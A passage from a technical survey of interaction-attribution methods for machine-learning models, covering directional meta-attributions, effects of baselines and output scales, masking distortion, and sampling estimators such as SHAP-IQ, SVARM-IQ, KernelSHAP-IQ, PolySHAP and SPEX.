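With integrated gradients as the attribution method, the polynomial's score for x₁ is x₁ when x₂ is masked and x₁ + I/3 when x₂ is kept, so the effect of x₂ on the score of x₁ is I/3. The score for x₂ is 0 when x₁ is masked and 2I/3 when x₁ is kept, so the effect of x₁ on the score of x₂ is 2I/3. The table compares these results with those from two other attribution methods and from the serial methods. Gradient × input is a simpler attribution method that multiplies each input by its gradient, without integrating along a path.

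| Method | x₁ alone | x₂ alone | Effect of x₂ on x₁'s score | Effect of x₁ on x₂'s score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serial Shapley value | x₁ + I/4 | I/4 | I/4 | I/4 | x₁ + I |
| Integrated Hessians | x₁ + I/9 | 4I/9 | 2I/9 | 2I/9 | x₁ + I |
| Meta-attribution of the Shapley value | x₁ | 0 | I/2 | I/2 | x₁ + I |
| Meta-attribution of integrated gradients | x₁ | 0 | I/3 | 2I/3 | x₁ + I |
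| Meta-attribution of gradient × input | x₁ | 0 | I | 2I | x₁ + 3I |

All three meta-attributions keep the joint term out of the individual effects. They also have a property that Baniecki and colleagues call hierarchical efficiency:

$$\phi_i=\varphi_{i\to i}+\sum_{j\neq i}\varphi_{j\to i}.$$

Hierarchical efficiency, meaning that a part's scores sum to its attribution, follows from the efficiency of the Shapley value, because νᵢ equals φᵢ→ᵢ when no other part is present and φᵢ when all of them are. The scores therefore sum to the model's output only if the attributions do. Gradient × input attributes a total of x₁ + 3I to an output of x₁ + I, so its meta-attributions also sum to the wrong total. Hierarchical efficiency also does not rule out leakage. Integrated Hessians leaks but still has the property, since its scores x₁ + I/9 and 2I/9 add up to φ₁.

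A theorem connects the method to two earlier indices, Shapley-Taylor and Sum of Powers. If the attribution method is the Shapley value, the individual effects equal the single-part scores of Shapley-Taylor at order 2, and the scores for each pair's two directions add up to its Shapley-Taylor pair score. If the attribution method is integrated gradients, the same relations hold for Sum of Powers.

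The proof for Shapley-Taylor uses the AND expansion. The Shapley value gives part i a share m(S)/|S| of each AND term that contains it. In the game νᵢ, this share appears only when the other |S| − 1 members are present, so the second Shapley value divides it equally among them, and each other member j gets m(S)/(|S|(|S| − 1)). Exchanging i and j doesn't change this number, so the effect of j on i's score always equals the effect of i on j's score, and each is half of the Shapley-Taylor pair score. In the "never fails" game, "never" has a Shapley value of −1 without "fails" and +0.5 with it, so "fails" changes the score of "never" by +1.5. "Never" changes the score of "fails" by the same amount, and the two effects add up to the joint term of 3.

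### What direction means

An interaction directed from j to i means that masking j changes the score of i. Baniecki and colleagues give an example using the language model Gemma 3 and a prompt about a chest scan that shows no "pulmonary embolism". They used AttnLRP, an attribution method that passes credit for the output backward through the network's layers. Including "embolism" raised the score of "pulmonary", but including "pulmonary" lowered the score of "embolism". A single score for the pair would merge these two effects.

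Direction does not mean that the model processes j before i, or that information flows from j to i. In the polynomial, the ratio between the two directions is 1:1 if the analyst starts from Shapley values and 1:2 if the analyst starts from integrated gradients. Without an attribution method, the function alone does not define a ratio. One network could compute I by squaring x₂ first, and another by multiplying x₁ by x₂ and then by x₂ again. Their meta-attributions from integrated gradients would be identical because both networks compute the same function. In game A, no such score could show whether the model identified the town before the country.

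Some directional scores can be nonzero without an interaction. The bivariate Shapley value, which Aria Masoomi and colleagues proposed in 2022, counts the model's output only when part i is present and then divides it among all the parts. For the polynomial, its score from x₁ to x₂ is x₁/2 + I/2. Removing the joint term from the function leaves a score of x₁/2, even though the output then does not depend on x₂.

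### Cost and access

Masking methods need only the model's outputs, so they work on models that the analyst can access only through an interface. They can treat a whole sentence as one part as easily as a word. Integrated Hessians requires the model's weights, a continuous representation of the input and usable second derivatives. Meta-attributions require masking and whatever the underlying attribution method requires, which for AttnLRP includes access to the network's layers.

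Gradients require less computation than masking when there are many parts. Each row of the Hessian takes one extra backward pass, so 500 parts and 50 sample points take about 25,000 backward passes. Measuring every pair with nothing else present would take 125,251 masked runs, and averaging over contexts would take many more. For ten parts, masking requires less computation, with 56 runs compared to about 500 backward passes.

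Janizek and colleagues timed the methods on small networks, explaining 1,000 inputs each time. With 500 features, estimating the SII from only 200 samples would have taken about 1,000 hours, so they did not finish the run. In a separate test with ten features and 20 known pair interactions, Integrated Hessians identified the largest interactions about as well as the SII and Shapley-Taylor. Its speed therefore came with little loss of accuracy in that test, but the network was small and the task contained only pair interactions. Baniecki and colleagues consider Hessian-based methods too computationally demanding for large inputs.

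Meta-attributions use repeated attribution instead of second derivatives. One attribution run on a masked input scores all the parts that remain, so exact results for every pair take up to 2ⁿ runs for an input of n parts. Baniecki and colleagues compute exact results for inputs with fewer than 20 parts and use sampling for longer ones. For Gemma, they allowed 32(n − 1) masked inputs, or 3,168 for a prompt of 100 tokens (the words and word fragments the model reads).

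The extra runs helped in a test on CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image. Baniecki and colleagues combined four pictures into a grid, named all four objects in the text and measured the share of the interaction score that linked each word to the right picture. An attribution method called Grad-ECLIP scored 0.25, the same as chance, because single-part scores cannot link particular words to particular patches. Its meta-attributions scored 0.84. Two slower methods designed for interactions scored 0.79 and 0.86, so the advantage of meta-attributions over them is mainly speed. For language models, the evidence consists of 21 hand-picked prompts, and Baniecki and colleagues acknowledge that a rigorous comparison would also need to measure faithfulness.

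## How masking and the output scale change the interactions

All the indices and gradient methods above explain a number that the analyst defines by choosing an output scale, such as probability or log odds, and a baseline to replace the masked parts of the input. Either choice can create an interaction, remove one or reverse its sign without any change to the model, so an interaction is a property of the model, baseline and scale together.

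### Probability, log probability and log odds

Suppose a model gives the correct answer with probability 0.1 when two sentences are both masked, 0.3 when only one of them is masked, and 0.9 when neither is.

| Scale | Neither | Either one | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, p | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Log probability, ln p | −2.30 | −1.20 | −0.11 | 0 |
| Log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)) | −2.20 | −0.85 | 2.20 | 1.69 |

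The log probability shows no interaction because each sentence triples the probability, with or without the other. The log odds show a large one because adding a sentence multiplies the odds by about 4 when the other is absent and by 21 when it is present. If the probability with both sentences were 0.8 instead of 0.9, the interaction would be +0.3 in probability and −0.12 in log probability.

Log odds are well suited to combining evidence because independent pieces of evidence multiply the odds, so their effects add in log odds. If the probability starts at 0.5 and each of two sentences multiplies the odds by nine, the probability rises to 0.9 with one sentence and 0.988 with both. The interaction is zero in log odds but −0.31 in probability, because probability cannot rise above 1. An analyst who used probabilities would call these independent sentences redundant. The scale also affects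 the scores of single features. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) shows that when a model is additive in log odds, a feature's Shapley value depends on the other features if the output is measured in probability, but not if it is measured in log odds.

Some interactions keep their sign on every increasing scale. A test for this compares the outputs for both parts and for neither with the outputs for each part alone. The interaction is positive on every increasing scale if the larger output of the first pair exceeds the larger of the second, and the smaller exceeds the smaller (one of these comparisons may be a tie). Game A, where the model needs both sentences, passes this test, and so does "never fails". The example in the table fails it, because 0.1 is less than 0.3. The test needs no extra model runs. Even when an interaction passes, its size still depends on the scale.

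### Turning generated text into a number

A classifier already outputs numbers, but a generated answer must first become one. Kang and colleagues take the model's answer to the full input, with tokens y₁ to yₘ, and measure how probable it remains when the model receives the masked input x_S:

$$v(S)=\frac1m\sum_{t=1}^{m}\log p(y_t\mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1},x_S).$$

v(S) is the negative log-perplexity of the original answer. Dividing by m rescales all the interactions for one answer equally but makes interactions hard to compare between answers of different lengths. Using perplexity itself, exp(−v(S)), would change the interactions as any other change of scale does.

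The score measures only how likely the model is to produce the original wording. It can fall because the model now gives a wrong answer, declines to answer or gives the same answer in other words, and we can't tell which from the score alone. The log scale also treats a rise from one in a million to one in ten thousand the same as a rise from 1% to 100%, even though the model would still almost never produce the answer in the first case. And because v(S) is an average over tokens, a strong interaction on one decisive word can be hard to detect when it is averaged with fifty routine ones.

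A less obvious problem is that the calculation gives the model the earlier words of the answer. Suppose the original answer in game A is "She was born in Warsaw, which is in Poland". When the model assigns a probability to "Poland", "Warsaw" is already in its context, even if the analyst has masked the sentence that names the town. The score therefore leaves out part of the dependence between the two sentences.

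Kang and colleagues mention the alternative of generating a new answer for each masked input and measuring its similarity to the original answer, which gives credit for paraphrases. For multiple-choice questions, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, use the log odds of the correct answer's token. *Using Shapley interactions to understand how models use structure* (2024) keeps the whole vector of logits, computes an interaction for each entry and reports the length of the resulting vector. That length reflects changes to any possible next word, but it has no sign, so it cannot distinguish synergy from redundancy.

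### The choice of baseline

Suppose a model outputs x₁x₂, and we explain its output at (1, 1). With a baseline of 0, the output is 0 unless both inputs are present, so the interaction is 1 and the single Möbius coefficients are 0. With a baseline of 0.5, the output is 0.25 with neither input present, 0.5 with either one alone and 1 with both. The interaction is then 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.25, and each single coefficient is also 0.25.

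For baseline values b₁ and b₂, the interaction is (x₁ − b₁)(x₂ − b₂). It is negative if one input is above its baseline and the other below. It is zero if either input equals its baseline, so a black patch in a photograph cannot interact with anything when black is the baseline.

*Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values* (Ren, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) shows that a poor baseline can increase the number of terms. For example, suppose a model outputs w(x₁ − 2)(x₂ − 3) and the input is (3, 4). A baseline of (2, 3) gives one term, an interaction of w. A baseline of (1, 1) gives four terms: a constant of 2w, individual effects of −4w for x₁ and −3w for x₂, and an interaction of 6w. In general, a product of this form with m wrong baseline values can split into as many as 2ᵐ terms.

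They therefore define the best baseline as the one that leaves the simplest explanation, and train baseline values to achieve this. They also measured how much of the interaction effects remained after masking or appeared because of it. Among the standard methods, replacing pixels with their average value did best on handwritten digits (0.30, where lower is better) and worst on small colour photographs (0.80). Their learned values scored 0.22 and 0.12. But if the analyst chooses a baseline because it produces few interactions, finding few interactions is weaker evidence about the model.

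Absence can be even harder to define for data other than images. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) points out that tabular data rarely have a neutral reference value, and that switching between zero, the mean and the median can fundamentally change an explanation.

### Three ways to remove a part

A fixed baseline needs only one model run for each set of kept parts. A marginal average replaces the masked parts with values from many other examples, whether or not they fit the kept parts, and averages the outputs. A conditional average uses only values that fit the kept parts, so v(S) is the expected output given only those parts.

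Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, describe all three with functional ANOVA (analysis of variance). This statistical method writes a model F as a constant plus functions of one input, of two inputs and so on. The value of a group S and its component are

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}_{x_{-S}\sim P}\bigl[F(x)\bigr],\qquad f_S=v(S)-\sum_{L\subsetneq S}f_L,$$

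where x₋ₛ stands for the inputs outside S and P is the distribution that supplies their values. Subtracting the components of all smaller groups within S leaves its Möbius coefficient. The removal method enters only through P, which is a single point for a fixed baseline. If the inputs are independent, the marginal and conditional averages agree. If the model is also a weighted sum of products of distinct inputs, a fixed baseline at the average input gives the same components again.

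When inputs are dependent, the three methods can disagree completely. Suppose two inputs are always equal, with values +1 and −1 equally likely. The table gives their interaction at (1, 1) for two models.

| Model | Fixed baseline of 0 | Marginal average | Conditional average |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₂ | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| x₁x₂ | 1 | 2 | 0 |

For the additive model, the conditional average fills in the missing input from the one that remains. The value is 2 with either or both inputs and 0 with neither, so the interaction is 2 − 2 − 2 + 0 = −2. This comes from the correlation between the inputs, since the model only adds them. For the product, every real example has an output of 1, so the conditional average is 1 for every set of inputs and the interaction is 0, even though the model multiplies its inputs.

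The marginal average gives an interaction of 2 for the product because it draws both missing values from the same example, which makes the output 1 with both inputs masked and 0 with one masked. If the two values were drawn separately, the output with both masked would fall to 0 and the interaction to 1. Kumar and colleagues note that Kernel SHAP draws the values jointly, while an earlier method, Quantitative Input Influence, draws them separately.

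This suggests a way to separate interaction in the model from correlation in the data. An additive model has no interactions under any fixed baseline or marginal average, so an interaction that appears only under the conditional average comes from the data. For normally distributed inputs with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ, the formulas from Fumagalli and colleagues give x₁ + x₂ a conditional interaction of −2ρ at (1, 1). Negatively correlated inputs would therefore look synergistic in a model that only adds them. One experiment used four inputs, one of which had no effect in the true function. With a correlation of 0.9, all four had equally high conditional scores when each was the only known input. Scores from a fixed baseline did not change with the correlation.

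A trained model can also contain interactions that are absent from the process that generated its data. Oh (2026), in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, trained models on noisy data from a purely additive function and computed k-SII. The largest false pair score in a random forest was about 4% of the output's standard deviation, while the true function gave zero. Such a score can describe the forest correctly but mislead anyone using it to learn about the process that generated the data.

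### Masked text unlike the training data

A sentence full of mask tokens is unlike most of a language model's training data. BERT learned to fill in mask tokens, but only about 15% of the tokens were selected for prediction, and generative models such as Llama trained without mask tokens. Qin and colleagues maintain that a mask token removes a word's meaning without creating unfamiliar inputs. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, disagree and list mask tokens among the replacements that distort predictions. In their main example, an image model correctly detects a brain tumour but switches to "healthy" when black patches cover irrelevant areas and leave the tumour visible. They found that the distortion depends strongly on what fraction of the input is masked.

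A fully masked input may not get a neutral score. A sentiment model that Fumagalli and colleagues tested gave "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable" a score of 0.81 on a scale from −1 to 1. With every word masked, the score was 0.54. The attributions for this sentence therefore account together for a rise of only 0.28.

The effect of masking on interactions depends on how the distortion grows with the number of masked words. If each additional masked word shifts the output by the same amount, only the scores of individual words change. But if k masked words shift it by ck², the joint effect of every pair changes by 2c in every context, even if the two words are unrelated. Nearly identical interactions across all pairs may therefore be an artifact of the mask.

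Sridhar and colleagues correct the distortion by fitting a separate linear function of the model's logits for each fraction of parts masked, so that predictions on masked inputs agree better with those on the originals. This consistently reduced their measure of bias on medical images, exam questions and tables, and it often worked better than retraining the whole model. They tested its effect only on LIME and SHAP scores. Because the correction varies with the amount of masking, it will change the joint effects, and the resulting scores describe the corrected model rather than the original.

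The analyst could delete words instead, but deleting "never" leaves "Her acting fails to impress", a natural sentence with the opposite meaning. A language model could also write a plausible replacement, but it may write "never" again, and then its learned correlations affect the scores as they do in a conditional average.

For models that take an image and a question, *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) checks masking methods directly. It removes the whole image with each method and compares the answer probabilities with those the model gives when it receives only the question. A faithful method should give the same probabilities. This check works because the question makes sense without the image. There is no similar natural reference for a sentence with half its words removed.

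### The critique by Kumar and colleagues

Kumar and colleagues call the choice between marginal and conditional averages a catch-22. A conditional average requires a model of how all the inputs depend on each other, and it can credit an input that the function never uses. It also causes the duplicate problem, in which adding a copy of one input changes the scores of the others. A marginal average avoids these problems but runs the model on impossible inputs. If the third column is always the product of the first two, replacing it alone creates an impossible row, and the model's output on that row affects the explanation of a normal one. In 2020, Dylan Slack and colleagues exploited this weakness by building models that discriminate on real cases but behave differently on the artificial inputs that Kernel SHAP uses, so the explanations look fair.

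Their other objections apply even to independent inputs. If a model multiplies d inputs that each average zero, every input gets a Shapley value of f(x)/d, even when one is far larger than the rest. People also can't determine from a positive score what to change. For a model that outputs 2 − (x − 1)², where x is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, the input x = 1 has a Shapley value of +2, yet raising x further lowers the output.

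Interaction scores partly answer the objection about products. For a product of d inputs, the Möbius expansion assigns the whole output to the group of all d inputs and nothing to smaller groups. This shows that no input has an effect without the others, but it doesn't show which input is largest.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* defends dependence on the baseline more generally, arguing that it is a fault only if researchers leave their baseline unstated or present their scores as the only correct ones. This answers the objection that the scores are arbitrary, but a stated baseline can still produce impossible inputs. The model's outputs on those inputs are real, so the scores do describe how it responds to masking. The dispute is about whether that response helps explain what the model did with the original input.

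*Shapley Sets* (Sivill and Flach, 2023) gives interacting inputs a single joint score. For the function x₁ + 2x₂x₃ from the first section, where all three Shapley values are 1, the method gives 1 to x₁ and 2 to the group of x₂ and x₃. With a conditional average, it also puts duplicates in one group, so listing a copy no longer shifts credit between groups. But joint scores lose detail. If a interacts with b, and b with c, all three end up in one group, and such chains could join nearly all the words in a sentence.

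### How stable the interactions are

In recent tests on six tabular data sets, Oh explained a random forest's predictions first with a marginal average and then with values from similar rows, which approximates a conditional average. The share of the explanation due to interactions changed by at most 0.07. The importance ranking of the inputs changed more, with rank correlations between 0.47 and 0.82. The largest changes affected correlated inputs such as latitude and longitude. The share could stay stable even if different pairs of inputs interacted under the two methods.

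*TN-SHAP-G* (2026) compares three baselines for masking atoms in a network that classifies molecules. The standard deviation of the output over maskings was about 0.2 when masked atoms took average feature values and about 6.5 when all their features were set to one, so the scores had to account for much more variation in the second case. A fast approximation of the exact scores was accurate for single atoms under all three baselines, but its cosine similarity to the exact pair scores fell from 0.87 when features were averaged to 0.72 when they were set to one.

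Qin and colleagues kept the mask the same and changed the text around the masked words. They gave 50 open language models multiple-choice questions in templates that differed only in details such as capital letters and separators. When a model's answer changed, about half of its large interactions reversed sign, and only 3% to 7% kept their sign and roughly their size. Even when the answer stayed the same, most large interactions changed sign or changed in size by more than a factor of two. In one question, the interaction between "lay" and "eggs" stayed near 0.6, while the interaction among "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" went from 0.52 to −0.06.

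Larger groups were generally less stable than smaller ones. Some of this instability may come from the arithmetic, since errors in AND terms grow with their order. The method also divides the output between AND and OR terms, and dividing it differently for each template could move weight from one term to another. The result still casts doubt on treating a single large interaction as a fixed rule that the model follows.

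None of these three tests keeps a language model's prompt fixed and changes only the mask. An analyst can do this for any prompt by repeating the calculation with a second mask, which doubles the number of model runs.

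## The cost of computing interactions and estimates from sampling

Exact SII or BII scores require the model's output on all 2ⁿ masked inputs. For 20 sentences that is 1,048,576 runs, which take 29 hours at a tenth of a second each. For 30 sentences, the runs take 3.4 years. The analyst must also compute, store and read the very large number of scores that a long input produces.

| Parts | Masked inputs | Pairs | Triples |
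|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 190 | 1,140 |
| 200 | about 10⁶⁰ | 19,900 | 1,313,400 |
| 1,000 | about 10³⁰¹ | 499,500 | 166,167,000 |

The number of model runs does not always rise with the number of scores. Computing the Möbius coefficients of all the pairs among 1,000 parts takes 500,501 runs, about one per score, while computing the SII of just one of those pairs takes 2¹⁰⁰⁰.

### Hardness and its exceptions

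An exact method cannot skip any of these runs unless it uses knowledge of how the model works. Every output has a non-zero weight in every SII and BII score, so a different output on one untested input would change every score.

Interactions may be hard to compute even with a complete formula for the value function. *SVARM-IQ* (Kolpaczki, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) cites a 1994 proof by Xiaotie Deng and Christos Papadimitriou that computing the Shapley value is NP-hard. A fast algorithm that worked for every such formula would also solve a large class of problems that have no known fast algorithm. Some formulas are easy, though. If v is a short list of AND terms, the analyst only has to divide each term's weight among its subgroups.

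Decision trees are also easy. A tree asks yes-or-no questions about the input and outputs the number stored at the leaf where the answers lead. With a fixed baseline, a masked input reaches a given leaf exactly when it keeps every part in some set R and masks every part in another set L. Thies and colleagues give the SII contribution of a leaf with output c to a group S within L ∪ R:

$$\frac{(-1)^u\,c}{(a+b+1)\binom{a+b}{a}},$$

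where u is the number of S's members in L, and a and b are the numbers of parts in R and L that are not in S. For example, suppose a leaf outputs 1 if parts 1 and 2 are present and part 3 is masked. It adds 1/2 to the score of parts 1 and 2, whose joint effect is 1 without part 3 and 0 with it. It adds −1/2 to the score of parts 1 and 3. Summing over the leaves gives an exact score in time proportional to the size of the tree, and linearity extends this to forests of many trees.

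Thies and colleagues use a method called GraphSHAP-IQ to compute exact scores for some graph networks, which classify objects such as molecules. Each layer of such a network passes information only between neighbouring nodes, so after a few layers a node's output still depends only on nearby nodes. If the final prediction is the sum of the node outputs, distant nodes cannot interact. In transformer language models, attention can connect distant words directly, so analysts estimate the scores from a sample of masks.

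### Permutation sampling

Permutation sampling closely follows the definition of the SII. The analyst shuffles the parts and adds them one at a time. Whenever the members of a group appear consecutively, the analyst measures their discrete derivative given the parts before them. A group's estimate is the average of its measurements over many shuffles.

Each shuffle leaves most groups unmeasured. With 20 parts, one shuffle takes 40 model runs and measures the 19 adjacent pairs out of 190, so each pair is measured once per 400 runs on average. For triples, only 18 of 1,140 are adjacent.

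For Shapley-Taylor scores, the members need not be adjacent. One shuffle then measures all 190 pairs, but it takes 211 runs.

### Using every mask for every score

In *SHAP-IQ*, Fumagalli and colleagues avoid this waste by rearranging the definition. They write out each discrete derivative and collect the terms that contain the same output:

$$I(S)=\sum_{T\subseteq N}(-1)^{|S|-|S\cap T|}\,p\bigl(|S|,\,|T|-|S\cap T|\bigr)\,v(T).$$

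Here p is the index's weight for a context of the given size. The sum now covers the same masked inputs for every group, and only the weights differ, so each model run contributes to every group's score.

Suppose there are four parts and the model sees only parts 1 and 2. In the SII, this output has a weight of +1/3 for the pair 1–2, which is fully present, +1/3 for the pair 3–4, which is fully absent, and −1/6 for each of the other four pairs, which have one member present. These weights sum to zero, so the output shifts credit between pairs without changing the total. Fumagalli and colleagues prove that the estimates of k-SII and Shapley-Taylor scores therefore keep the efficiency property, no matter how few masks the analyst samples.

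SHAP-IQ draws masks at random, multiplies each output by its weight and divides by the probability of drawing that mask. The average of these numbers is an unbiased estimate, so it would equal the true score on average over many repetitions. To reduce noise, the method first subtracts v(∅) from every output. It also runs every mask that keeps very few or very many parts, because there are not many of them. With 20 parts, only 422 masks keep at most two parts or at least 18.

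In tests on film-review excerpts of 14 tokens and images cut into 14 regions, SHAP-IQ estimated the SII more accurately than permutation sampling did. Explanations up to order 4 became even more accurate when Fumagalli and colleagues dropped the random masks and kept only the exhaustive part, because the random masks had added more error through noise than they removed by reducing bias.

### How the error grows with the order

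Thies and colleagues derive a bound on this noise for SII estimates that reuse every mask. They assume size-uniform sampling, which first draws the number of parts to keep, with all numbers from 0 to n equally likely, and then a random mask of that size. If the analyst draws M masks and no output exceeds B in magnitude, the variance of an estimate is at most of order

$$\frac{B^2\log n}{M}\ \text{ for single parts},\qquad \frac{B^2\,n^{k-1}}{M}\ \text{ for groups of } k\ge 2.$$

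For pairs, n^(k−1) is 20 with 20 parts and 200 with 200. For triples, it is 400 and 40,000. These figures leave out constants, but the proof contains an exact factor to use in place of log n or n^(k−1). For pairs it simplifies to

$$(n+1)\left(2+\frac{4H_{n-1}}{n-1}\right),\qquad H_{n-1}=1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1{n-1}.$$

The table uses the exact factors with B = 1. Its last two columns give the largest possible standard deviation with 10,000 masks and the number of masks that guarantees a standard deviation of at most 0.1.

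| Group | Parts in the input | Exact factor | Standard deviation, 10,000 masks | Masks for 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single part | 20 | 7.6 | 0.03 | 760 |
| Single part | 200 | 11.8 | 0.03 | 1,200 |
| Pair | 20 | 57.7 | 0.08 | 5,800 |
| Pair | 200 | 426 | 0.21 | 43,000 |
| Triple | 20 | 395 | 0.20 | 40,000 |
| Triple | 200 | 21,478 | 1.47 | 2.1 million |

An AND of three parts with weight 1 gives its triple a score of 1. With 200 parts and 10,000 masks, noise as large as the bound allows would hide that score. Actual estimates can be much less noisy than the bound, but a model that always outputs 1 reaches the bound exactly, even though all its interactions are zero. Subtracting v(∅) removes the noise for this model, but not in general.

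The large factors come from rare masks with large weights. For a pair in an input of 200 parts, the mask that removes only those two parts has an SII weight of 1/199. Size-uniform sampling draws it about once in four million masks, so the estimator multiplies the model's output on that mask by 20,100 to compensate. This mask and the one that keeps only the pair account for nearly half of the bound. Running all masks of these two sizes solves the problem for short inputs, but with 200 parts it takes 39,800 runs.

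Banzhaf interactions are easier to estimate. The BII gives every output the same weight apart from its sign, so the analyst can keep or mask each part with equal probability and use the same masks for every group. The variance is then at most 4ᵏB²/M regardless of the input's length, and 6,400 masks keep the standard deviation for triples at or below 0.1. Sampling masks in proportion to the size of one group's SII weights gives the same bound, but those masks suit only that group.

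### SVARM-IQ

Kolpaczki and colleagues reduce the noise by sorting similar masks into sets called strata. Each stratum for a pair contains the masks that keep the same members of the pair and the same number of other parts. With 20 parts, each pair has 4 × 19 = 76 strata. Every mask belongs to exactly one stratum of each pair, so it still updates all the scores.

The method averages the outputs within each stratum, then combines the averages using the signs and weights of the chosen index, so differences between strata no longer add noise. If a model's output depended only on how many parts it received, one mask per stratum would give exact scores. SHAP-IQ's estimates would still vary with the random draw. For the SII of a pair, the mean squared error is at most 2/M times the sum of the variances within the strata, where M is the number of masks left after an initial round that puts at least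 one in every stratum.

Kolpaczki and colleagues tested this on an image cut into 16 patches. With 5,000 of the 65,536 possible masks, the estimates looked almost identical to the exact scores, while permutation sampling made obvious errors with the same number of runs. The method can also use the same masks to estimate several indices and orders at once. But the number of strata grows quickly, from 14,440 for all pairs among 20 parts to about 2.1 billion for all triples among 200.

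### KernelSHAP-IQ

Kernel SHAP and Faith-Shap both use a weighted regression. In *KernelSHAP-IQ*, Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024) found such a form of the SII for pairs. A year earlier, the SHAP-IQ paper had called it unlikely that anyone would find one for the SII.

Their method fits one order at a time. It first runs Kernel SHAP and subtracts the resulting additive prediction from the outputs, then fits pair scores to what remains. In this second fit, a pair with score I contributes −I/2 when exactly one of its members is present and nothing otherwise. This is because k-SII subtracts I/2 from each member's Shapley value and adds I when both are present, which cancels the two subtractions.

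The "never fails" example has a score of 0 with neither word, −1 with only one word and +1 with both. Each word has a Shapley value of 0.5, so adding these values gives predicted scores of 0, 0.5 and 1. Subtracting the predictions from the actual scores leaves 0, −1.5 and 0, and setting −I/2 = −1.5 gives the correct interaction of 3.

With more parts, the second regression weights a mask that keeps t parts by

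$$\binom{n-4}{t-2}^{-1}\qquad\text{for } 2\le t\le n-2$$

and gives masks outside this range a very large weight. Fumagalli and colleagues prove that if the regression includes all masks and the large weight grows without limit, it returns the exact SII of every pair. For triples and larger groups, they rely on conjectures that held in their numerical checks.

KernelSHAP-IQ clearly beat the three sampling methods on models that predict house prices and bicycle rentals. On film reviews of 14 tokens, it matched SVARM-IQ for pairs and did better for triples. But errors in its Shapley values carry over into the pair scores, and from there into the triple scores. A regression needs at least as many masks as it has unknown scores, so fitting pairs among 200 parts takes at least 19,900 model runs. Thies and colleagues consider the number of runs impractical when there are many higher-order terms.

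### Better Shapley values from fitted interactions

Fitting interactions can help even if the analyst only wants scores for single parts. Kernel SHAP fits an additive function, so it treats every joint effect as an error. These errors distort the estimates when the regression uses only a sample of the masks, but not when it uses all of them.

Fumagalli, Witter and Musco (2026), in *PolySHAP*, add interaction terms to the regression and then convert the result into Shapley values. If e denotes the fitted coefficients, the conversion is

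$$\phi_i=e_i+\sum_{S\ni i,\;|S|\ge2}\frac{e_S}{|S|},$$

which divides each interaction equally among its members. They prove that the result approaches the true Shapley values as the sample grows to include all masks, whichever interactions the analyst adds. If the analyst adds every group up to order k, the fit estimates Faith-Shap scores.

PolySHAP also explains why paired sampling, a common trick, works so well. Paired sampling runs each mask together with its complement, which keeps exactly the parts that the first one masks. Fumagalli and colleagues prove that Kernel SHAP with paired sampling gives the same Shapley estimates as a regression that also includes all pairs, provided there are enough masks to fit the larger regression. Intuitively, a single part's parity term changes sign between a mask and its complement, but a pair's term does not, so the regression can separate their effects.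 Adding pairs therefore does not improve the estimates under paired sampling, and improvement starts with triples.

Fumagalli and colleagues compared the methods on 15 explanation tasks with 8 to 101 parts. With paired sampling, adding all triples to the regression gave the most accurate Shapley values on several tasks with up to 30 parts. With 60 or more parts, the gains were modest because the regression could include only a small share of the triples. An input of 101 parts has 166,650 triples, and the tests allowed at most 20,000 model runs. The gains on the smaller tasks suggest that joint effects among three or more parts were large enough in those models to distort ordinary Shapley estimates.

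### The shapiq library

*shapiq* (Muschalik, Baniecki and colleagues, 2024) is a Python library that brings these methods together. It computes 18 indices and related quantities exactly, including Möbius coefficients and all six indices compared earlier. At its release, it had seven estimators for interactions, seven for Shapley values alone, and a fast exact method for tree ensembles.

The shapiq documentation describes exact computation as feasible for small inputs, such as those with 5 to 14 parts. Muschalik and colleagues stored the outputs for all masks of their test cases with up to 16 parts, so that other researchers can check new estimators without running the models again. Thies and colleagues, who built on shapiq, ran every mask only for inputs with up to 25 parts. An input with 25 parts requires 33.6 million outputs.

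For longer inputs, the analyst chooses how many times to run the model, and the library estimates the scores from those runs. An introductory example uses 1,024 runs to estimate interactions up to order three. That many runs would cover every mask of a ten-part input but less than 0.1% of the masks of a 20-part input.

Direct evidence of accuracy is also mostly limited to short inputs, because measuring an estimator's error requires the exact scores. The tests of SHAP-IQ, SVARM-IQ and KernelSHAP-IQ on language models all used 14 tokens, and the SHAP-IQ and KernelSHAP-IQ papers used longer inputs only with synthetic functions whose interactions were known. The current version of shapiq also includes ProxySPEX, which searches for the few large interactions in a long input instead of estimating a score for every group.

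## Finding the large interactions in long inputs

An input of 100 sentences contains about 79 million groups of two to five sentences. A few thousand model runs are too few to score them all accurately. But if only a few hundred have a sizeable effect, an analyst can search for those and ignore the rest. SPEX, ProxySPEX and ProxySHAP make this search practical, but each depends on assumptions about how a model's interactions are arranged.

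### Few large interactions, of low order

SPEX looks for Fourier coefficients, which are the weights of parity terms. Kang and colleagues assume that these coefficients are sparse, meaning that nearly all 2ⁿ of them are close to zero. They also assume low order, meaning that the large coefficients belong to small groups, usually of fewer than five parts.

Measurements on language models support sparsity, at least for inputs short enough to compute every interaction. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) took 20 inputs for each combination of model and data set, sorted all the interactions by size, and found a few large ones and a long tail near zero. Qin and colleagues found that the largest 3% to 5% of interactions nearly reproduce a model's outputs on every masked version of an input. However, SPEX needs the number of large interactions to stay small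 as the input grows, and a small percentage can be a large number for longer inputs. Three percent of the interactions among ten parts is about 31, but among 20 parts it is more than 31,000.

### Sorting coefficients into bins

SPEX starts with a patterned set of masks. The pattern can be described with b switches, each connected to a random half of the parts. A part is present when an odd number of the switches connected to it are on, and masked otherwise. The 2ᵇ settings of the switches give 2ᵇ masks, and the analyst runs the model on each.

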